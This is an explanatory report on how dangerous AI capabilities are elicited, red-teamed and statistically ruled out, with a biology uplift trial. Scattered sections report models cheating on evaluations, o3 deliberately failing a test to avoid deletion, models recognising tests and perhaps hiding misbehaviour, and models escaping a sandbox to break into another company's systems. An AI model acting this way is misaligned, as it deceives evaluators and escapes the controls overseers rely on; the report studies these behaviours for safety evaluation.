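If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance per attempt therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who tries once would probably record a failure on a task that an attacker who tries 20 times would probably get the model to solve.

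This calculation can give the wrong answer if the 5%, like the 50% in METR's time horizon, is an average over many tasks. The table shows three models that all solve 5% of tasks on the first attempt.

| How the 5% arises | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every task | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| A 10% chance on half of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
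| Certain success on one task in 20, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Evaluators can tell these models apart by running each task repeatedly, but not from a benchmark average. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that real models fall between the first row and the last.

The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. They also gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, which often happened on HealthBench. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but a person following a laboratory procedure may not find out until weeks later, after using up the materials.

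AISI reports that Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, each success costs $200. A criminal may well pay that for a way into a company's network, so a 5% success rate on such a task is not very reassuring.

### How much effort is enough?

No tester can try everything, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically do. A lone novice would use ordinary tools and advice from the internet, while a state could afford specialists and large amounts of computing time. Some developers keep test-only versions of their models that refuse fewer requests and may have extra training in the dangerous subject. When such a version fails a task, that is much better evidence of inability than a failure by the public version,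 which may simply have refused.

The Forum also recommends a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Companies explain little in their documents about how they set this margin. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 25% for explaining how the company accounts for later improvements in its capability assessments. The company mentioned a "safety buffer" but didn't explain which improvements the buffer allowed for or how it chose the buffer's size.

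Strong elicitation can be dangerous. In one evaluation, AISI gave models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters, to reproduce what a capable attacker could do. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through the anonymity network Tor. AISI noted that the public can't use the models under these conditions. The set-up was reasonable for estimating what the models could do, but the incident shows that testers of capable models need secure systems as well as good prompts.

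### When the floor is too high

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if it reflects ability rather than luck, and testers can inflate a score without meaning to. Suppose they try 50 prompts on the same 20 questions, and the model's real success rate is 50% with every prompt. If luck varies independently between prompts, there is a 65% chance that at least one prompt will score 75% or more. Testers who report only the best prompt's score will then overstate the model's ability, and the more prompts they try, the larger the overstatement is likely to be.

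The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished adjusting. They should also record which settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

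Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried it on some cybersecurity tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads the transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores, and as far as it knows, none has been counted.

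Reading transcripts doesn't always rescue the measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

- as failures, which is METR's standard method: about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40
- left out: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400
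- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Even the lowest is questionable, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That seems sensible, but OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is weak evidence about any one model.

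### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Outsiders rarely see how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified calling certain models safe, and made two main criticisms.

First, the companies didn't say what result would change their conclusion. OpenAI tested its o3 model on four biology tests. It considered one nearly saturated because o3 did so well, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and didn't explain what results would have shown that o3 could do so. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. In cybersecurity, OpenAI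 said that its models didn't succeed sufficiently at professional-level exercises, although one system had solved 70% of them.

The second criticism is weak elicitation. Stein-Perlman gives these examples:

- Meta reported low scores on some hacking tests. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later allowed for several attempts, the score became about 0.72.
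- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.

Stein-Perlman admits choosing these cases because they were bad, since too little was public for a systematic study. They show that large errors happen, but not how common they are. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Weak elicitation also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta correctly concluded that its model wasn't dangerous, but from a test that couldn't support that conclusion.

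In the comments, one reader also asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as remembering a long project and learning from it. If so, a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to a weapon maker, so weak elicitation matters less. That is a fair point about what scores mean, but a company that relies on it should say so and explain what evidence would be enough. The same commenter couldn't see why Anthropic had judged one of its models possibly dangerous and a similar one safe.

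Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. That can justify keeping a prompt secret, but not the number of attempts, the token budget or, in most cases, the score that would have changed the decision.

The criticism of elicitation loses some of its force once a company stops claiming that its model is below a threshold, because a higher score wouldn't change the decision to apply safeguards that are already in place. The argument has moved to the next threshold up, where elicitation still matters. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 against its higher threshold for biological weapons in June 2026, it called the result "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination*,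 an outside assessment of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's report on the later Mythos 5.1, reports a suspicion of poor elicitation in one automated test but says that more information would be needed to be certain. Stein-Perlman had made much the same complaint about earlier reports.

### Models that recognise tests

Elicitation assumes that the model is trying to succeed, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment".

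Models could recognise tests fairly well by 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues asked models and people to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on ordinary conversations, and people scored 0.81. On transcripts of AI agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and people scored almost 1. These scores are for older models, and they don't show whether the models would recognise a test without being asked or change their behaviour if they did.

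*Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test along with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. The experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, where nobody gives them such a reason.

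Evaluators look for underperformance mainly by reading what the model wrote while it worked. They search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, often using another AI model, and check a sample of its results by hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report any such remarks alongside the score. Evaluators also vary the wording of questions and compare different tests of the same ability. If a model solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind, they have reason to look more closely, although uneven abilities can produce the same pattern.

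A model may recognise a test without saying so, so the absence of remarks about being tested proves little. GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being tested less often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, quoted by Forkast, warned that the model might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might just be less visible. Forkast prefers the second explanation because the new model reasoned more often about how its work would be graded. That is weak support, since evaluators could count this reasoning only because it was visible.

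METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, so METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes little visible misbehaviour hard to interpret, since a model that had improved would look the same from outside. METR says telling the two apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

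### Red-teaming as a procedure

Better elicitation gets more out of the tests that evaluators already have. Red-teaming is meant to find abilities that nobody wrote a test for. It is less standardised than benchmark testing, but a careful exercise goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Scope.** The organisers decide which harm to investigate, which kind of user to imitate, which tools and how many hours to allow, and when testers must stop. A team told only to look for anything dangerous can't say afterwards what it has covered.
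2. **Recruitment.** They find people who would recognise a dangerous answer. A chemist can tell whether a fluent set of instructions would work, and most other people can't. Some exercises add non-experts, to learn what the model gives to people who don't know what to ask.
3. **Search.** Testers follow whatever looks promising. If the model gives a half-useful answer, they can ask about the missing half, supply a tool or approach the problem from another side.
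4. **Recording.** They keep full transcripts, the model's version and settings, the hours spent and the approaches that failed. Without the failures, a reader can't tell a thorough search from a short one.
5. **Conversion.** The organisers turn each important finding into a test that they can repeat on other models.

Suppose a biologist discovers that a model can work out from a photograph why an ordinary experiment failed. One success could be luck, so the organisers could collect 60 photographs of harmless experiments with known faults, write a scoring rule, and test this model, its predecessor and a few biologists on them. They would then know how often the model succeeds, whether the ability is new, and how the model compares with the biologists.

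AISI went through similar steps with cheating, which is a tendency rather than an ability. Its researchers found examples of cheating by hand, then built an automated monitor to find more. They revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used the examples found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI used the monitor to compare models over hundreds of runs, but it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

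### Fixed tests and open search compared

| | Fixed tests | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many examples of the tasks that designers thought of | Anything within the scope that testers think to try, but few examples of each |
| Repeatability | High: the next model can take the same test | Low: other experts would search differently |
| Meaning of a null result | The model failed these tasks with this elicitation | These people didn't find the ability in the time they had |

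If a model fails every attempt at a fixed test, testers can use the number of attempts to calculate how high its true success rate might still be. They cannot do the same when red-teamers find nothing, because nobody knows how many approaches remain untried. But one well-documented success in red-teaming can refute a claim that a model lacks an ability.

The Frontier Model Forum describes automated tests as quick but limited, and expert red-teaming as slower but better able to explore complicated scenarios. Developers therefore use both. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview covers expert red-teaming, automated tests and trials with human participants. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of that report, more than a dozen experts took part, and their median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently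 produce new insights. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

The experts' comments help explain the conclusion, which a benchmark score couldn't do. They reported that the model preferred complicated approaches to practical ones and had trouble telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. But the median of 2 summarizes opinions rather than measuring a success rate. It also doesn't show the highest ratings, which matter most if one capable attacker would be enough.

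The number of experts matters as well. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 also rested mostly on red-teaming, and *Review of the CB risk determination* calculates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. If each expert had a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability, and they searched independently, three experts would all miss it 34% of the time, and twelve would all miss it about 1% of the time. In practice, experts with similar training try similar things, so adding more of them helps less than this suggests, and a team with varied backgrounds is more useful than a larger team with similar ones.

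Readers can't evaluate a red-teaming exercise if the company reports only that it happened. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but Stein-Perlman found that it shared results only from the multiple-choice tests. Even a well-reported exercise may become less informative over time, since *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) suggests that human red-teamers may become ineffective as systems surpass them.

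## When failed tests show that an ability is absent

One success without cheating proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that its success rate is zero. Testers can still calculate how high the rate could be under the test conditions and compare that with the rate that would be dangerous.

### Ten failures and three hundred

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat the claim that a model lacks an ability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester starts by assuming that the model has the ability, and drops the assumption only if it makes the results very unlikely:

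1. Choose a threshold *p*₀, the success rate at which the ability would matter, and an acceptable risk of error, usually 5%.
2. Run *n* independent trials and count the successes, *k*.
3. Calculate the chance of getting *k* or fewer successes if the true rate were exactly *p*₀.
4. If that chance is 5% or less, conclude that the true rate is below *p*₀. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

When every trial fails, *k* is zero and the chance in step 3 is (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*₀ gives

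*p*₀ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the highest success rate that *n* straight failures leave open at 95% confidence.

| Failures in a row | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The approximation 3/*n* is good for more than about 30 trials. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and use it for side effects that haven't yet appeared in a clinical trial. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

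The 95% means that a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 299 trials only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that fails all 299 is 95% likely to have a true rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the tests.

A test can continue after a success, but it then needs more trials. Showing that the success rate is below 1% takes 473 trials if one of them succeeds, and 628 if two do. A single success in 520 trials proves that the ability exists, but it also suggests that the rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate should succeed about five times.

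Tests of this size often fail to clear models whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row. To have an 80% chance of doing so, its true rate must be about 0.075% or lower. Statisticians call a test underpowered when it has too few trials to be likely to reach a correct conclusion. Ten trials, for example, can't show that a rate is below 1%, even if the model fails all of them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting a missing ability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

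Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the sizes of eight public safety benchmarks with the sizes needed to support claims that an ability is absent. Most of these benchmarks count harmful answers, so they measure willingness as well as ability, but the same arithmetic applies. Seven of the eight were large enough to show a rate below 1%. None could show a rate below 0.1%, since the largest had only 2,100 questions. A model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur recommends that developers who observe no harmful answers also report the upper bound on the rate, which is 0.57% for a test of 520 prompts. This would require no extra testing and would let readers see whether the test was large enough for the claim.

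### Stopping early and testing for many abilities

Testers usually look at the results as they come in, which can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a tester wants 299 failures in a row and restarts the count after every success, perhaps blaming a fault in the set-up each time. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 5% chance of failing 299 times in a row on each count. Over ten counts, the chance of at least one such run is 40%, and a tester who never gives up will eventually get one.

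Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, which lets testers check the results after every trial. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester names a dangerous success rate and a safe one, say 1% and 0.1%, and tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at the safe rate than at the dangerous one. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. Once the ratio reaches 20, the tester can stop and conclude that the true rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the tester checks.

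With no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials. A fixed test that allows for two stray successes would need 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent. Their version doesn't help a tester who had planned the minimum number of trials, because no test with a 5% error rate can show that the success rate is below 1% in fewer than 299 trials. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) extended Wald's method to audits in which the tester also chooses each new case based on earlier results. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, but they warn against concluding that a system is robust in general just because a weak auditor found nothing.

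Testing for many abilities creates more chances for error. If a model had twenty dangerous abilities, each exactly at its threshold, tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Here that allows 0.25% per test and raises the number of failures required for each from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a less strict Simes correction, which ranks the results before comparing them with their limits.

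Whether a developer needs to correct for running twenty tests depends on the claim. A correction is needed if the developer reports on each ability separately, since any false all-clear could mislead somebody. It is not needed if the developer claims only that the model lacks all twenty abilities, and makes that claim only if every test clears it. The claim is false if even one ability is above its threshold, but the test for that ability would still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If testers instead assume the model is safe and look for evidence of danger, dividing the 5% by twenty makes a real danger harder to detect.

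### Small rates and large numbers

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 100 successes. Even 0.1% would produce ten.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. As a partial remedy, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query, which may be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

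That improves on reporting zero, but a tenfold error could easily change a release decision. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes tactics.

### When 300 failures are really 30

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 trials. But if the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, repeated attempts add no information, so the testers have only 30 independent trials and can't rule out a success rate as high as 9.5%.

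For models somewhere in between, as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, a standard correction from survey research. *m* is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how closely attempts at the same task agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Kaur describes this correction as a first-order approximation.

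Readers often can't make the correction because developers count different things. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one Anthropic result is a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, while a Google report on Gemini describes 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. An OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less useful, since it may have been rounded down.

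A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. One trial can still be good evidence if testers know how often the campaign succeeds. In an example of Kaur's, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Testers can estimate the 90% figure by running the campaign on a positive control, which is a model they know has the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. That figure would show how strongly an unsuccessful campaign suggests that the ability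 is absent.

### Dividing a long task into steps

Running a long task hundreds of times is expensive, so testers sometimes divide it into steps and start the model at each one. Google DeepMind researchers did this in 2024 with a four-step task. Two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked how many attempts these results would support before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the results support up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the steps it has completed.

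The difference is so large because the two risks grow at different rates. If the model has a small chance *p* of passing each step, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴ when failures erase its progress, and (*Bp*)⁴/24 when they don't. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16. Real attackers often keep their progress (a hacker who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails), so the lower figure may be the better guide for many cyberattacks.

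Both figures also assume that no hidden cause links the attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing each of two steps. If the steps are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. But if both depend on whether the model understands the problem, it may pass both 10% of the time.

Models may also find ways to complete a task that the testers didn't plan for. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared success rates estimated from individual steps with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The estimates were good when only runs that followed the planned steps counted as successes. When any correct final answer counted, the true success rate lay outside the 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. These estimates were consistently too low, so a safety claim based on them would understate what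 the model can do.

### From a failed proxy to a missing ability

For the worst harms, testers can't run the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an amateur using AI to build a biological weapon. Testers can instead check whether a model helps an amateur pass a written test about making a pathogen.

A model that fails a proxy task may still be able to do the harmful task, unless the harmful task requires success at the proxy. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this dependence among the assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. Failure at an easy, necessary step is much stronger evidence of inability than failure at a hard step that the model may be able to avoid. A model that can't explain basic laboratory technique is unlikely to guide a novice through a whole procedure,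 but a model that fails to write one difficult exploit may find an easier way into a system.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the argument that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker and chooses practice hacking tasks to represent each one. The tests must show that, for example, a non-expert with the model doesn't perform as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer must also state what could defeat the argument, such as tasks that don't represent real attacks. The template relies on monitoring after release for new kinds of attack, which can't be listed in advance.

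A larger sample doesn't make a proxy more representative or make up for weak elicitation. On the hacking test where better elicitation raised a model's score from 5% to 100%, more trials with the original set-up would only have measured the 5% more precisely. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that current evaluations can't establish upper limits on what a system can do.

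This seems too strong for misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart partly concede. Testers need only outdo the likely attackers, so if they have better access, try hard and still find the model far below the threshold, they have a good argument. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* accepts such arguments for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise calls for a large margin of safety. For an AI system that might cause harm by itself, testers need to know its full ability, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody knows how to measure that.

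### Do precursors give enough warning?

Developers also use failed tests to make claims about models they haven't built yet. They test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If today's model lacks the precursor, they infer that somewhat larger models will lack the dangerous ability and that it is safe to continue training.

Testers may infer that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails tests for a precursor ability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set out three assumptions behind this inference. The dangerous ability must require the precursor, testers must be able to elicit the precursor when it is present, and the gap in training compute between the two must be large enough for testers to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability arrives. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a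 back door in complicated code, but Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify such an order rigorously or predict the size of the gap. Both abilities might appear together if they depend on the same underlying improvement.

Even a real gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be too short, because it has to exceed the time between tests plus the time the developer needs to respond. If the precursor is the ability to do four-hour tasks and the danger begins at sixteen hours, the time horizon has to double twice between them. When the horizon doubled every seven months, that gave the developer 14 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it gives about seven. A developer that tests every three months and needs four months to improve its security would have almost no time to spare.

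There is some evidence that precursors exist. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that combines a signal from inside the model with a gradual change in its behaviour to predict when an ability will appear during training. The warning came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, which would be about day 84 of a steady training run if the ability appeared on day 100. That is enough time to prepare a test or pause the run, but probably not to build new safeguards. The method works only for an ability that somebody has already named, and the 84% figure remains unexplained.

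Developers can depend less on precursors by also testing for the dangerous ability directly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, recommends dividing testing effort between tests near the current limit of AI ability and tests for more severe dangers. This limits how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed if the expected warning never comes.

Barnett and Thiergart would go much further and have regulators stop development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They think several of the assumptions can't be justified at all today, so a strict version of this rule would halt most work on leading models. A regulator unwilling to halt that work could still require developers to publish their assumptions, so that outsiders can see which ones a safety claim depends on.

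Precursors matter less for misuse, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can still decline to release it. But withholding a model doesn't prevent harm it causes during testing. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broken into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

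## From test scores to real effects: the case of biology

A model's test score may understate how dangerous it is or overstate how useful it would be to an attacker. Biology is a good field for studying whether scores overstate risk, because researchers have tested models on written questions, asked forecasters what a high score would mean, and then given the models to novices in a laboratory.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

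In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions describe complicated experiments that have gone wrong and ask how to fix them. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in each expert's own speciality.

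This is good evidence that o3 could answer hard written questions about failed experiments better than most virologists, but weaker evidence that it could help a novice. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. A novice would have to notice that an experiment had failed, work out which details to report, and recognise a bad answer.

Some newer tests come closer to the decisions people make in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models real laboratory records up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. It covered 20 such decisions and scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next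 one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it.

With one run of each of 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the best score is wide, from 34% to 48%. A model could also lose points for a good experiment that the laboratory did not choose. Even so, models much stronger than o3 seem to have trouble with an ordinary part of laboratory work, which few people would have guessed from the VCT.

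### What experts expected a high score to mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The median expert's answers included these:

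| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would make it harder to trick models into giving dangerous help and would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

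Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The early VCT result does not show that the annual risk has risen to 1.5%. A single person who held both the 0.3% and the 1.5% estimates would have to accept that conclusion. That person must also have thought the result at most 20% likely (0.3 ÷ 1.5), even if they saw no risk without it. But the two figures are medians, which may come from different people. Also, someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and has to imagine it in early 2026 will probably imagine faster progress in other abilities too, and that progress may not have come with the early score.

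### How to express uplift

An uplift trial measures practical help more directly, as the difference in success rates between people who have the AI system and a control group without it:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to report the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. Anthropic has also reported its trials this way. The ratio is easy to understand and allows rough comparisons between studies that use different scales.

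For a risk claim, the difference in success rates is usually more useful than the ratio because it shows how many more people succeed. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, or from 10% to 14%, 40 more people in every thousand succeed, but the ratios are 5 and 1.4. A ratio also becomes unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, one lucky success in the AI group could produce that result.

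Many published ratios compare scores for written plans, but a plan that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work, because one serious mistake can make the whole plan fail.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work up to that time. Earlier trials were short or had ten or fewer participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI.

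From late June to late August 2025, participants could work in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. They worked alone and were given goals but no instructions. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together represented the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
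|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

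None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the cell culture result comes closest. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%), and chance would produce one that large 2.5% of the time. However, the researchers didn't correct for testing four tasks. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%, so this result is only suggestive.

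Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

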